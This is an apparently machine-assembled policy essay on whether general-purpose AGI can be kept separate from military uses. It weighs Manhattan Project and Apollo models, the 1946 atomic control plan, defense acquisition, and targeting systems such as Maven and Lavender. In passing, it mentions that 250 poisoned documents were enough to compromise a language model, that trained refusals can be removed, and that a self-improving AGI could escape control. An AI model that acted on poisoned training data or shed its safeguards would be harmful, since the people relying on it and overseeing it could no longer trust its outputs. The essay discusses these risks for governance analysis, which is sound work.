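# Whether general-purpose AGI can be kept apart from military uses

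## What it would mean to keep AGI apart from military uses

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches or exceeds people at most cognitive work. Armed forces, intelligence services and cyber units do a great deal of cognitive work, such as planning, translation, programming, reading satellite images, designing equipment and paperwork. An AGI could therefore do much of their work, even if the company that built it intended it for accountants and chemists. People who expect AGI disagree about whether anyone could keep such a system civilian, and about what that would involve.

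The disagreement sharpened in November 2024, when the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which reports to Congress, recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program" to acquire AGI. Three months later the US energy secretary, Chris Wright, called the AI race "Manhattan Project 2". Gibbons (2026) recounts both episodes in *The Manhattan Project Mindset* and judges that, of the fifty or more analogies applied to AI, the nuclear one appears to have won out.

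A government could set up a national AGI project without buying the companies. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (2025) describes a route through the Defense Production Act, a law under which the US president can compel firms to accept defense contracts and can control the distribution of essential supplies. A government that used the law to corner the supply of computing power might stop everyone else's largest training runs. Military dominance also need not be the project's main aim. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) sketches a "US National Project" and allows for milder versions, which could differ on this point, among others.

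Critics worry that an AGI program run by the defense establishment would drift toward weapons. In *Beyond a Manhattan Project for Artificial General Intelligence*, Chessen and Martell (2025) argue that the original Manhattan Project was a secret, military-led effort with a single intended use, and that an AGI program built on the same pattern would also tend to look for a "wonder weapon". Martell was the Pentagon's first chief digital and AI officer. They would rather follow the model of the Apollo program, which civilians ran in public.

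Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, gave the opposite answer in 2024 in *IV. The Project*, a chapter of his essay series Situational Awareness. "Whether nominally private or not," he wrote, the AGI project will be "integrally a defense project". He grants that AGI will have civilian applications, as nuclear technology did. If he is right, the project cannot drift from civilian to military use, because it will have been a defense project from the start.

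Some people oppose a Manhattan Project for AGI but still support military uses of AI. Tegmark (2024), in *Max Tegmark on AGI Manhattan Project*, calls an AGI race a suicide race because nobody knows how to control the result, but he favors "Tool AI" that would strengthen defence, industry and medicine. State ownership is also a separate issue from military use. Ackerman (2026), in *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies*, compares AI to a weapon of mass destruction, but he wants to take it away from a few rich owners to protect people's jobs, freedom and lives.

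### The terms

Sources differ on how capable a system must be to count as AGI. *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025) lets each contributor choose a definition, but most describe a system that does a general range of valuable tasks at least as well as people, with some autonomy. Forethought's *An international project to develop AGI* sets a much higher bar, requiring the system to do essentially every economically useful task more cheaply than the relevant humans at any level of expertise. The difference matters for military use because a system well short of Forethought's bar could still do plenty of staff work.

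"Superintelligence" usually means a hypothetical AI far beyond human ability, but since the autumn of 2026 the US government has also used "super intelligence" as a name for AI in general, so a federal document that uses the term may concern an ordinary chatbot. President Trump suggested the new name at the United Nations, and Scripps News' *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'* (2026) distinguishes this usage from the researchers' one. He then ordered federal communications to adopt it, though the order did not automatically replace the legal definitions of artificial intelligence, according to MundoNow's *Trump Creates New Federal Force for Superintelligence* (2026). Some experts call the new term more aspirational than accurate, as Terrill (2026) reports in *What AI's rebrand to 'super intelligence' means for the Pentagon*. The Sanders bill adds to the confusion by defining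 superintelligence partly as AI that exceeds human cognitive performance on most tasks, which is roughly what many people mean by AGI.

A *general-purpose technology*, like electricity, has uses across most of the economy. A *dual-use* technology has both civilian and military applications. Some technologies are both, but a uranium centrifuge is only dual-use, because it can make reactor fuel or bomb material but most of the economy has no use for it. CFG's *Double-edged tech* takes this definition of "dual-use" from the Wassenaar Arrangement, an export-control agreement among 42 countries, and notes that an American rule on pathogen research applies the term more broadly, to any research that might affect public health, agriculture or the environment.

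Existing export rules fit general-purpose systems badly. As CFG explains, the Wassenaar Arrangement covers software for developing weapons but exempts software that is generally available to the public. A model that is open to any subscriber and can help an engineer develop a missile falls partly into both categories.

*Model weights* are the numbers, set during training, that make up a model. Anyone with a copy can run the model and train it further, which is why Aschenbrenner describes stealing the weights as stealing the system. *Safeguards* are the trained refusals, filters and monitoring that stop a model from being used for certain purposes. They are added to a system that is already capable, so a model that refuses to explain something may still contain the information.

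*Custody* means who physically holds and operates the weights, whether the developer, a cloud host or a government. It affects the safeguards because the operator decides whether to leave the filters running. Several parties can also share custody. Forethought proposes encrypting the weights of an international AGI and giving each founding country a part, perhaps using Shamir's Secret Sharing, which splits a secret so that only a set number of holders acting together can rebuild it.

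### Four places to draw a line

An engineer, a legislature, a sales department or a general could be told to keep AGI civilian, and each would have to hold back something different.

An engineer would draw a *capability* line, which in the strict sense means that the system lacks the knowledge or skill to do the prohibited task. One clause of Forethought's draft treaty for its international project requires that the models be unable to help rogue actors with catastrophic plans, such as developing novel bioweapons. Another requires that nobody can realistically alter the models to make them unsafe. The second clause matters because a model that merely refuses would pass a test of the first until someone trained the refusals away.

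Lawmakers and funders control a project's *purpose*, meaning its stated aim according to its founders, funders and governing rules. Apollo's purpose, for example, was civilian, but it still produced advances in guidance and propulsion that Chessen and Martell count as dual-use. A separation based on purpose governs what a program pursues and funds, but not what others can do with the results.

Limits on *access* restrict who can get the system, regardless of what it can do or what it was for. Since October 2022 the United States has banned exports of advanced AI chips to China. The ban covers the chips used to build and run models rather than the finished models, and it affects Chinese civilian firms as well as the Chinese military. It does not restrict what the Pentagon can buy. Access limits always target particular parties, and keeping AGI from a rival's army would be a very different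 policy from keeping it from every army.

The last place is *use*, where the military has the system but may not use it in certain ways. In early 2026 Anthropic objected to the use of its AI model, Claude, for domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. Pentagon officials replied that they had no plans for such surveillance and would keep humans overseeing unmanned weapons, but that a private firm could not restrict how the Pentagon uses AI (The Nation, 2026). The two sides disagreed about who gets to decide which uses are acceptable, whether or not they disagreed about the uses themselves.

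A line based on use also needs categories. *Weapons use* means selecting or striking targets, or designing weapons. *Intelligence use* means collecting and analysing information on people or adversaries. *Support use* means work such as logistics, maintenance and paperwork. A developer could forbid weapons use and allow support use, or draw the line somewhere in between.

Some of these lines can fail while others hold. If a foreign intelligence service steals the weights, the program's stated purpose, list of approved customers and terms of use will not constrain it. Only a missing capability would, and only for as long as further training cannot supply it. A government that wants to be able to move the line later, however, will probably prefer one on access or use, because changing a contract is easier than retraining a model.

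A single project can set several kinds of limits at once. Forethought's draft treaty includes the clauses on capability and a preamble that commits the project to "safe, secure and beneficial" AGI. It lets countries in good standing buy access to some models and promises those countries that nobody will use the AI to violate their sovereignty, but it contains no general ban on military use. Most actual proposals fall somewhere between full separation and none.

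### Four claims that people run together

Arguments about a national AGI project often move quickly from "AGI could do military work" to "so it hardly matters who builds it, or why". At least four claims lie along that path:

- Every AGI could serve military ends.
- Some military will use it.
- Militaries will use it for weapons.
- The purpose of the program that builds it makes no difference.

The claim that every AGI *could* serve military ends is about the system, and it nearly follows from the definition of AGI. Herbert Lin, a researcher at Stanford, told Scientific American that computers can be applied to everything, so "AI can be applied to everything in weapons". He was speaking of present-day AI in nuclear work, but his reasoning applies even more strongly to more general systems.

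The claim that some military *will* use AGI is a prediction about people. According to *Keep the Future Human* (2023), military and intelligence leaders see AGI as a potential revolution in military affairs, perhaps the largest since nuclear weapons, which gives them a motive to use it. Still, one can accept that a military could use AGI and doubt that any will, for instance because one expects that generals will not trust a system whose behavior they cannot test. The prediction would come true if even one army used AGI through a single subscription.

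Weapons use is narrower than military use. An army that used AGI only to schedule truck repairs and process pensions would confirm the prediction about military use, but it would not be evidence of weapons use. Aschenbrenner makes the stronger forecast that superintelligence will be, at least at first, the most powerful military weapon.

Unlike the others, the claim about purpose is a comparison. It concerns two programs that arrive at the same system, one with a civilian charter and one under a defense ministry. If purpose makes no difference, the two will not differ in how much of the system's work goes into weapons, how soon, under whose orders, or with which safeguards, and a rival government will draw the same conclusions from watching either one. Chessen and Martell flatly disagree. They think the choice between an Apollo and a Manhattan Project will shape how AGI develops and who benefits.

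It is less clear that anyone holds the strongest version of the claim. Aschenbrenner comes closest, but he argues in much of his essay that a government-run project would have better security and a saner chain of command than a startup. He clearly thinks the organization of the program matters, but he thinks nobody can choose whether national security will dominate it.

The claim about capability can be true even if the claim about purpose is false. *An AI Manhattan Project is Not Inevitable*, a reply to Aschenbrenner on LessWrong, illustrates this most clearly. It accepts his premises that investment will grow enormously, that this will lead to AGI, and that AGI will be essential to military competition. It then applies a similar argument to electricity, which was powerful, spread fast, and is essential to every tank and missile. Yet no government ran a Manhattan Project for electricity.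 Private firms spread it, and armies became customers, often not the largest ones.

The post also suggests that governments can separate a general technology from a weapon built on it by leaving the early steps of production open and keeping the last few secret. For example, an adversary who has electricity and jet engines still cannot build a stealth bomber without the particular engineers and blueprints. Many decisions lie between the general technology and the weapon, and a program's purpose can influence them.

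So the step from "could" to "makes no difference" requires another premise, that a general system is too close to a weapon for any decision along the way to matter. That premise is false for electricity. For AGI it is in dispute, as *An AI Manhattan Project is Not Inevitable* acknowledges. The paper agrees that governments will fight to lock everyone else out if AGI turns out to be a single oracle-and-army that completes any task on command, but says they need not if it is "intelligence on tap", an input that each user must combine with tools, context and infrastructure.

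Purpose could also fail to matter for political and legal reasons rather than technical ones. A government might let a civilian program run until it succeeded and then take it over. The program's charter would then have guided the work for years but had little effect on the outcome.

### Where the positions part

Aschenbrenner holds that a general system is military no matter who builds it. By contrast, Chessen and Martell hold that the way a country sets up and deploys AGI still matters a good deal, and the argument from electricity supports their view. China's policy of military-civil fusion seeks to overcome separation by joining the civilian and defense economies so that each can draw on the other.

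The technical part of the disagreement is about whether developers can leave military capability out of a system and still have a general one, and whether any safeguard can bind a government once it has custody of the weights. Other points depend on how institutions behave: where support use becomes weapons use, what happened when the Pentagon bought commercial general-purpose models, and whether states with latent capacity (the ability to build a weapon without having built it) tend to go on and build it.

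Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, in their chapter of Kreps and colleagues, fear that rival states may be unable to tell a civilian AGI program from a military one. The treaties on biological and chemical weapons ban agents according to their intended purpose, and people disagree about how well that model would work for AI. If AGI gave one country a decisive advantage over all the others, the advantage might come through new weapons or through an economy that had outgrown everyone else's.

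## The case that a general system is military whoever builds it

The case that AGI is military whoever builds it starts from the likeness between ordinary office work and the work of a military headquarters. At full strength it has four premises:

1. Planning, analysis, coding and design make up much of military work, and a system that does most cognitive work can do these.
2. Adapting the system to military work costs little compared with building it.
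3. A state that wants the system can buy it, compel its owner to provide it, copy it or steal it.
4. Rivalry with other states gives it a reason to.

The conclusion is that military use follows from capability, so developing the system in a civilian organization only delays that use. All four premises would still hold if the developer were sincerely committed to a civilian charter.

### Who holds it

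Much of the support for this case comes from Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe's chapter in Kreps and colleagues. They say AGI is dual-use because it can adapt to "virtually any cognitive task", so the same underlying system could optimize an economy or plan a war. They expect it to help with defense planning, weapon design and battlefield decisions. But they don't conclude that a general system is military whoever builds it, because they think governments can still redraw the line between civilian and military systems.

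Dasdan (2025) goes further in *The Tragedy of Productivity*, ranking AI as harder to govern than nuclear, biological and chemical weapons on all eight dimensions he compares, such as entry barriers and ease of verification. He calls civilian and military AI research "completely inseparable" and thinks it is impossible to restrict one while permitting the other, because they are "identical technologies with different deployment contexts". But he thereby concedes that the deployment contexts differ, so somebody could try to regulate those, and his opponents mostly want to discuss whether that would work. The paper is preliminary and has a single author, who discloses that he wrote it with AI assistance. He bases the inseparability claim on shared models, training techniques and hardware, not on measurements.

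Bächle and Bareis reject the term "dual-use" in *AI isn't a dual-use technology, it is inherently violent*. One of their reasons is universality. People can use AI for many purposes that nobody can fully predict, and its open-ended functions are already used in weapons. Another is autonomy, which lets a machine identify, track and engage an enemy in automated steps with no person involved. They accept that the same technologies can serve medicine, research, industry and education. So by "inherently violent" they seem to mean that AI always carries a potential for violence alongside its benefits, which is hard to distinguish from what most people mean by "dual-use". Their point about autonomy goes further than that, because it concerns the violent act itself and not just the staff work around it.

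### The atomic version of the argument

*The Acheson-Lilienthal Report* made a similar argument about atomic energy in March 1946. The US State Department published the report, a plan for international control written by a board of consultants that included J. Robert Oppenheimer. It said that developing atomic energy for peaceful purposes and developing it for bombs are "in much of their course interchangeable and interdependent". A country that promised to keep its program peaceful would therefore offer little more than its word, and its rivals would doubt it.

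The consultants did not think inspectors could solve the problem either. They cited an estimate that a single diffusion plant, which separates uranium isotopes, would need 300 inspectors. More important, they thought rivalry between nations would overwhelm an inspection system as long as nations ran such plants themselves.

This reasoning carries over to AI fairly well. If civilian and military work are largely the same, a rival will find it hard to trust a promise to do only the civilian part. But *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report* also identifies nuclear activities that could be separated from military work because they were "physically incapable of contributing to the making of atomic weapons", whatever the operator might want. These included radioactive tracers for medicine, small research reactors and, with some supervision, certain large power reactors. Uranium mining, enrichment, plutonium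 production and research on atomic explosives did not qualify.

Physics made that line possible. A bomb needs enough of the right material, and engineers can "denature" the material by mixing in an isotope that makes it far less suitable for bombs but still usable in a reactor. AI has no obvious equivalent. The same file of weights can be used to draft a sales contract or a military operation order. AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* (2025), by Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn, argues more broadly that the nuclear framework inflates expectations and distracts from practical rules for particular sectors.

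Trained refusals are perhaps the closest thing AI has to a denaturant. In a statement that the Department of State released in April 1946, Oppenheimer and eleven colleagues explained that denaturing could not by itself remove the danger. A country could build a plant to reverse it and process enough material for a significant number of bombs, probably in one to three years. That delay was useful only if other countries could be reasonably sure that no such plant already existed.

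Dasdan classes nuclear technology as separable because power stations run on low-enriched uranium and weapons need highly enriched uranium or plutonium. But the consultants' list of dangerous activities included enrichment by any known method, along with any plant that could make bomb material after minor changes. The separation Dasdan sees therefore depends partly on people monitoring what the plants produce.

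### Does a general system do military work?

Current systems offer modest support for the first premise. In *On the Military Applications of Large Language Models*, Johansson and Riihonen (2025) asked Microsoft's Copilot about possible military uses of language models, critically assessed its answers, and then examined which uses someone could build with Microsoft's commercial cloud services. They concluded that summarizing and generating text, which are a chatbot's most ordinary functions, directly help with many military uses. The study examined what is feasible and did not measure how well these uses would work in a war.

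The best objection comes from *Stop Saying "AI"* (2026), which catalogs the many kinds of AI system that militaries have or may soon have. It recommends discussing and regulating particular types of system and their applications rather than "AI" as such, even within the military. That is good advice about today's systems. The image recognition in a missile and the chatbot in a personnel office have little in common, so a claim about "military AI" that covers both is probably too vague to test.

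The objection is weaker against AGI, which by definition would do most of these cognitive jobs. It still applies to military jobs that need a small, fast program running on rugged hardware with no connection to a data center. A very large general model may be useless for those jobs, though it could help engineers write the small program. The premise still holds, because it claims only that cognitive work makes up much of what militaries do.

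### Is adaptation cheap?

Vaynman and Volpe predict that militaries will be able to convert civilian AI systems to military use in hours rather than months, because most of the changes will be to software and data. For example, a drone network that monitors crops could, with minimal adjustments, scout a battlefield or strike targets on it. Their historical case, the rapid arming of commercial drones in the 2020 war over Nagorno-Karabakh, shows that armies can adapt civilian equipment quickly, but we can infer little from it about how long a general AI system would take to convert.

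A better reason to expect easy adaptation is that developers don't have to build each application from scratch. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) explains that they first train a model broadly and then steer it with instructions, examples, extra training and external tools. A defense ministry could start from the same broad training as everyone else.

The same paper also contains the main objection. A model produces outputs. It may write an excellent plan for an air campaign, but that does not give it access to an air force. An agent adds machinery for choosing and carrying out actions, and a deployed service adds infrastructure, permissions and people who are responsible for it. How much autonomy a system has, and what it can reach, depends on those additions and cannot be inferred from how general the model is.

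Hickey (2024) similarly finds in *The GPT Dilemma* that it is generally hard for an outsider to tell military from civilian applications of these models, because the same data, algorithms and computing power can serve both. But he thinks the difficulty can vary significantly over a model's development and deployment.

*The End of the Foundation Model Era* (2026) takes the objection much further and claims that commercial and national security AGI are splitting permanently. It predicts that the military version will train on data that commercial developers cannot get, and that its evaluators will use operational requirements that public benchmarks miss. If so, adaptation could become a substantial development program of its own. But the trend seems too recent to call permanent, and even separate programs could share most of their methods.

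The premise is plausible if "adapting" means getting a model to do military tasks. It is much less certain if "adapting" means putting a tested system into service, in which case the cost of training may be the wrong comparison.

### Can a state get hold of it?

States differ in which routes they can use. The United States could try all four with an American company. A small country without large data centers might have to settle for a subscription, which the seller can cancel, and a stolen copy would be of limited use without the computers to run it.

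Dasdan argues that other actors may copy, steal or independently rediscover advanced AI capabilities, so even a decisive lead may be temporary. This argument supports the premise best for rich states with good intelligence services and plenty of chips.

A government's attempt to buy AI can also fail. According to *The End of the Foundation Model Era*, clearance and accountability requirements blocked Anthropic from some national security work, but SpaceX already met them through its launch contracts and Starlink satellite network. When SpaceX acquired Grok, a rival AI model, the government gained another possible supplier without the same conflicts over usage policies.

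That episode supports the premise as a claim that some AGI will serve the military, but weakens it as a claim that any given AGI will. A state that cannot get one company's system may well get a comparable one elsewhere, so its military will probably have advanced AI. But the first company's system could stay out of military hands in the meantime.

### Does rivalry give it a reason?

Dasdan models AI development as a game in which each player can hold back or accelerate. A player that accelerates gains a lead if the others hold back and avoids falling behind if they don't. Every player therefore accelerates, though Dasdan thinks they would all be better off if they all held back. He points to the war in Ukraine, where the two sides went from deploying dozens of drones a month to thousands within two years, despite earlier international talks about governing such weapons.

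Neither the game nor the drone figures quite establish the premise. Countries in the game choose between slower and faster development, and a country could accelerate for purely commercial reasons. The drone figures cover two countries that were already at war with each other, when nobody would expect much restraint.

Vaynman and Volpe argue that rivals also have reasons to keep military systems recognizable in peacetime. A visible arsenal deters, and it makes it possible to limit particular weapons later. They note that in the 1960s the United States and the Soviet Union deployed long-range missiles and space rockets in much the same way, but by the 1970s the missiles were in remote, hardened silos while the space rockets were still above ground. This is a useful objection to the idea that technology alone determines how separate two programs look. But it does little to weaken the premise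 about motive, because both countries kept their missiles, and Vaynman and Volpe want military AI to be recognizable, not absent.

### How far the argument reaches

The premises about cognitive work and adaptation are enough to show that an AGI could have military uses. The premises about access and rivalry make it very likely that some military will use one, even allowing for the objections.

The four premises do not show that militaries will use a general system for weapons. Rivalry presumably creates demand for better weapons as well as better staff work, but this is an assumption. Supporting it would require evidence about what armies are willing to delegate to a machine, and the premises contain none.

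The argument also doesn't show that a program's purpose makes no difference. It concludes that a civilian home only delays military use, but delay can matter a great deal. The 1946 plan relied on it. *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report* estimated that a nation that seized an atomic plant would need a year or more to produce enough weapons to influence a war, and counted that year as protection because other nations would see the seizure and could prepare. A delay of a few hours would give no such protection. The length of the delay is unknown for AGI, and to say that a civilian home "only" delays military use is to assume that the delay is short.

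A general system's capabilities make military use possible, but people still have to arrange it. *Crisis Governance at the Joints* (2026), a study of disaster-response technology, treats dual use as a movement of data, expertise, standards and procurement between civilian and military settings. For example, a flood-mapping system may later support border surveillance, and a category that rescuers devised may become an indicator of a security threat. Each time, somebody has to sign the contract or share the data, and they can sometimes decline.

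### Three conclusions from the same premises

People who accept most of this argument disagree about what to do, and some want to integrate commercial AI into national security work openly. *Attracting Commercial Artificial Intelligence Firms to Support National Security through Collaborative Contracts* (2025) calls AI the "quintessential dual-use technology" because it applies to any intellectual task and advances other fields, from robotics to hypersonic flight. AI also combines wide adoption with destructive potential. Railroads spread widely but had no destructive potential, while nuclear technology was very destructive but stayed relatively secure under government control. The paper proposes contracts designed to draw commercial firms into national security work. Aschenbrenner's phrase "integrally a defense project" reflects a similar view. Both positions need the further assumption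 that it is better for one's own government to have the capability than to leave it to others.

*The Acheson-Lilienthal Report* (1946) started from the interchangeability of peaceful and military atomic work but proposed international control. An Atomic Development Authority would carry out all the dangerous operations itself and license nations and their citizens to run the safe ones. It would spread its plants among countries so that a government that seized those on its own soil would gain no immediate advantage. According to the Nuclear Museum's note to Acheson's letter of transmittal (1946), Bernard Baruch, whom President Truman chose to present the plan to the United Nations, amended its terms, and the Soviet Union rejected the result.

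The idea still has supporters. Horowitz and Kahn report that when an interviewer asked Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, whether he worried about ending up like Oppenheimer, he advocated an international institution to govern AI. But the 1946 design is harder to copy if civilian and military AI can't be separated at all. The consultants could leave much of the nuclear field in national and private hands because they had found a way to separate safe activities from dangerous ones. They warned that a complete international monopoly would be "hard to live under". If AI has no safe part, an international authority would have to take over all of it, including chatbots. Vaynman and Volpe reject an AI version of the international nuclear inspectorate for a different reason, which is that inspectors would have to see too many military and commercial secrets. They prefer a "cartel" of leading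 states and companies that would require military systems to carry distinguishing marks.

The remaining option is not to build AGI. Dasdan argues that because military and economic AI are inseparable, stopping military AI would require stopping economic AI. He calls that "suicidal for a nation's productivity" and offers no plan for doing it. Tegmark does want to stop, but his reason is the danger of losing control, which on his argument would make AGI too dangerous to build even if no military used it. He argues that a system better than people at general problem-solving would also be better at AI research, so it could improve itself quickly.

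## The case that purpose, access and deployment still decide the outcome

People who expect someone to build an AGI capable of military work can still argue that this capability doesn't determine whether it will be used that way. They say a model is only one part of a military system, and the other parts take time, money and permission. They also count partial separation as success, such as when a civilian program keeps a general system out of weapons for several years, or lets an army use it for little besides paperwork.

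### From a general model to a fielded system

Suppose an army has an excellent general model and wants software that finds enemy vehicles and recommends which to strike. In *Is US Defense Acquisition Ready to Acquire AI-Enabled Capabilities?* (2026), Lugo and Davis followed such a program, an imaginary one, through the planning rules for the US Defense Department's main route for buying software. The imagined system combines images, radar and intercepted signals, and a human operator decides whether to act on its recommendations. It has to run on hardware near the front, where connections are poor.

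Before soldiers could use the model in Lugo and Davis's hypothetical program, the program office would have to obtain and label data, negotiate the rights to that data, design tests, protect the model against tampering, plan for retraining and decide how people would oversee it. Because the program is hypothetical, the study can't show how long these steps take. Lugo and Davis found that existing rules gave much weaker guidance on training data and retraining than on general cybersecurity, so each office would have to work out part of the process for itself.

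A general model has probably learned what a truck looks like from public photographs, but few radar images of a particular country's missile launchers are public. Hickey, who was at OpenAI when he wrote *The GPT Dilemma*, describes the usual remedy of training the model further on satellite and sensor data until it can detect an adversary's missile movements. This extra training costs far less than the original, but the data may be harder to get, since an army has to collect it with its own sensors and give security clearances to the people who handle it.

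It is also hard to know how much data is enough. The Cheongeom, a South Korean anti-tank missile, can lock on to targets using an algorithm trained on more than 800,000 frames of target images. *Stop Saying "AI"* estimates that this is about four to nine hours of footage at ordinary video speeds, and questions whether that is enough for a weapon that will probably kill the people in the vehicle. Running time is a crude measure, because engineers presumably chose the frames carefully. But the number of frames doesn't show how many landscapes, seasons and kinds of camouflage they cover either.

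Hardware also limits what the software can do. A drone can carry only so much computing power, and a model in a distant data center may respond too slowly to steer it. Better software doesn't extend a weapon's range either. Hickey points out that a model might predict a missile's path perfectly and still be unable to stop it, because interceptors have limited ranges and are expensive to repurpose.

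Testing is difficult because performance in one place is weak evidence of performance in another. Simmons-Edler, Lushenko and colleagues (2025), in *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications*, describe a weapon whose developers train it on many landscapes but test it only in temperate Europe. It may do badly in the tropics, and its operators may not notice. *SULAND v2* (2026) measured a similar effect in programs that look for landmines in images from drones and ground robots. The programs' ranking changed with the terrain, lighting and other conditions, and larger versions were not consistently more robust than smaller ones. These programs are far smaller than an AGI would be, so the result may not apply to one, but it is a reason not to assume that a bigger model will solve the problem.

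*When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation* (2026) concludes that a performance claim covers only the users, environments and conditions tested. But armies often want to know how a system will perform in a war that hasn't started, against an enemy who will try to fool it. According to *A Framework for the Assurance of AI-Enabled Systems* (2025), testers of defense AI may need more data than anyone can feasibly collect.

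Soldiers also have to learn to use the system, and their commanders have to reorganize work around it. The US Army's XVIII Airborne Corps did both with the Maven Smart System, targeting software it developed with several technology companies through a series of exercises called Scarlet Dragon. The series began in 2020 as a tabletop exercise, according to the U.S. Department of War. An officer of the corps said in a conference speech, reported by MeriTalk, that the original idea was to take in surveillance data, use AI to identify potential targets and pass them digitally to a shooter. By August 2024, C4ISRNET reported, the corps could pass on a target in under a minute.

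*Building the Tech Coalition* (Probasco, 2024), a case study from Georgetown University's CSET, found that the XVIII Airborne Corps had matched the best artillery firing efficiency in recent history with nearly 2,000 fewer soldiers. But officials quoted in DefenseScoop's *XVIII Airborne Corps, other units test their data prowess* (2023) said they could not simply hand the result to another organization, and that other units would have to reproduce it with their own data, missions and areas of operation.

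Four years is a long time in software, but the corps had to invent a way of working as well as adopt a program, so a second corps that can copy its methods should be quicker. The case also supports the opposing view, because it shows that an army can turn commercial technology into a working targeting system and gain a lot by doing so.

Finally, lawyers and officials have to approve the weapon. The Pentagon's Directive 3000.09 calls for "appropriate levels of human judgment" over autonomous weapons and for a new review after substantial updates to a model. As Simmons-Edler and colleagues note, the directive does not define "substantial", and critics, including some in the defense industry, warn that certain AI weapons may enter service without rigorous review. Review is probably the least dependable of these barriers, because a government in a hurry can relax its own rules more easily than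 it can obtain missing radar images.

Much military work does not involve most of these steps. Lugo and Davis contrast their targeting program with GenAI.mil, through which the Pentagon gives its staff licensed commercial generative AI. So the steps are a much better argument that a general model is far from being a weapon than that it is far from useful to an army.

### Separation by degree and by delay

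Hickey suggests measuring partial separation as a ratio. If progress in AI improves civilian capabilities by *x* percent, and military capabilities improve by *y* percent as a result, the ratio is *y/x*. When it is close to 1, a civilian program improves military capabilities about as much as civilian ones.

In 2024 Hickey judged the ratio to be low, because models were too unreliable for many military settings and armies would have to test them and retrain their staff. He gave no figure, and he expected civilian advances to reach the military more easily as those barriers fell. Still, a civilian program could achieve its purpose without perfect separation, as long as the ratio stayed lower than it would be if a defense ministry ran the program.

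The ratio leaves out how long a conversion takes, which also matters. Hickey argues that the longer it takes, the easier it is for other states to tell civilian from military use. A delay also gives legislatures time to write rules and rival governments time to negotiate, though it is worth much less if nobody uses it.

Hickey also concludes that limits on weapons platforms are more practical than limits on models. Civilian and military programs are hard to distinguish early in development because they use the same inputs. Training makes this harder, since a more capable and general model has more of both civilian and military uses. The difference becomes clearer once someone connects the model to equipment. Hickey rates hardware as highly distinguishable and software as moderately so. At deployment, the difference depends on how far civilian and military versions have specialized, and on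 how much civilian progress spills over.

*Stop Saying "AI"* advises judging particular systems rather than "AI" in general, which leads to a compatible view. One of its examples, GAMECHANGER, helps Pentagon staff search an enormous body of policy documents. Another, the Israeli system Lavender, uses phone records, social media connections and changes of address to score how likely people are to be a threat, and flags those with the highest scores for possible lethal action. An argument against Lavender may not apply to GAMECHANGER.

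The same paper observes that an intelligence system and a targeting system can make exactly the same mistake with different consequences, because people use the outputs differently. This strongly supports the view that deployment matters, since the technology could be identical in both cases. But the paper also warns that errors in routine office paperwork can affect military planning, and it cites research in which 250 poisoned documents were enough to compromise a language model. Limiting a system to fewer uses usually makes it less dangerous, but someone still has to check its output.

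Some proposals prohibit only a few military uses of AI. Simmons-Edler and colleagues want governments to ban AI from nuclear launch decisions and to ban "AI generals" that give orders to human soldiers. They propose international testing standards for other AI weapons. Companies can also set their own limits in usage policies. Such rules assume that armies will have AI, and they would be pointless if having it determined how armies used it.

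### How purpose shapes a program

Purpose can affect the outcome long before anyone decides how to deploy a system. *High vs. Low AGI* (Max, 2025) distinguishes commercial "low-AGI" from "high-AGI", which states develop for defense and intelligence. Max borrows the terms from international relations, where "high politics" concerns national survival and "low politics" concerns matters such as trade, so "low" does not mean less intelligent.

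In his account, low-AGI serves a broad market. Its developers can buy data commercially, answer to regulators and public opinion, and plan around quarterly earnings and product releases. High-AGI developers need secure data, which is scarce, and answer to the state, mostly in secret. They want a robust system that behaves predictably on a particular mission, and they set their schedule in response to threats rather than the market.

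These are archetypes, and Max calls for research to test them. Real programs already mix the two. A military that licenses a commercial chatbot, for example, is a high-AGI customer using a low-AGI product. The typology still helps trace how purpose could affect the work. A program that collects no classified sensor data and employs no one with a security clearance is further from a targeting system than one that has done both from the start, even if their models score the same on every public test.

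Max doesn't think purpose can keep the underlying techniques apart. He expects state programs to absorb commercial advances through hiring, reverse engineering and espionage. In his view, the boundary between commercial and state programs is political, and governments and companies fight over where it lies. The US ban on exporting advanced chips to China, for example, made a commercial trade a matter of national security.

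He nevertheless expects civilian cooperation to survive alongside military rivalry, as trade and energy cooperation between the European Union and Russia did for years after relations broke down in 2014. That comparison is weaker now, because Europe sharply cut its imports of Russian gas after the full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022. If AI follows the same pattern, civilian cooperation could last for years and then collapse in a crisis, when separation would matter most.

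Customers matter as well as founders. Hickey recalls that Fairchild Semiconductor, an early chip maker, once received up to 95 percent of its revenue from the military or NASA. Such a company has good reason to design for military needs, and he thinks its advances carry over to military use more readily. Many recent advances in AI have come from private companies that earn their money from civilians, so their products need more adaptation for military use. A large defense contract could change that even if the company's charter stayed the same.

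Simmons-Edler and colleagues make the most direct proposal for separation. They want universities and companies to disclose military funding and commit to separating civilian and military personnel, models, infrastructure and money. Students and junior researchers would do classified work only if they chose to, and review boards could examine the military implications of projects, much as biosafety boards examine dangerous experiments. Simmons-Edler and colleagues would let each institution write its own rules because they doubt that one policy could suit every country and sector.

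Their reasons mostly concern research. Defense funding can bring secrecy, make it harder to work with foreigners and draw scientists away from civilian problems. Militaries may also rush models into service in closed settings where few outsiders can find the faults. There is also a legal danger, because under Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions a civilian object that makes an effective contribution to military action can become a lawful target. It is unclear how this applies to a data center or a university laboratory whose models an army uses.

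Simmons-Edler and colleagues concede that the gap between civilian and military AI is "unusually small". They treat this as one reason to separate the institutions, because governments that see civilian research as a military asset will be tempted to restrict it. Their proposal for civilian-only research institutions might well protect a university, but it would not stop an army from using what the university publishes. Fujimoto and Benz (2026), in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*, point to partnerships in which defense firms build military applications on leading AI companies' models. An AI company could also, then, keep its own staff entirely civilian while a contractor adapted its models for military use.

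### Could AGI do the adapting itself?

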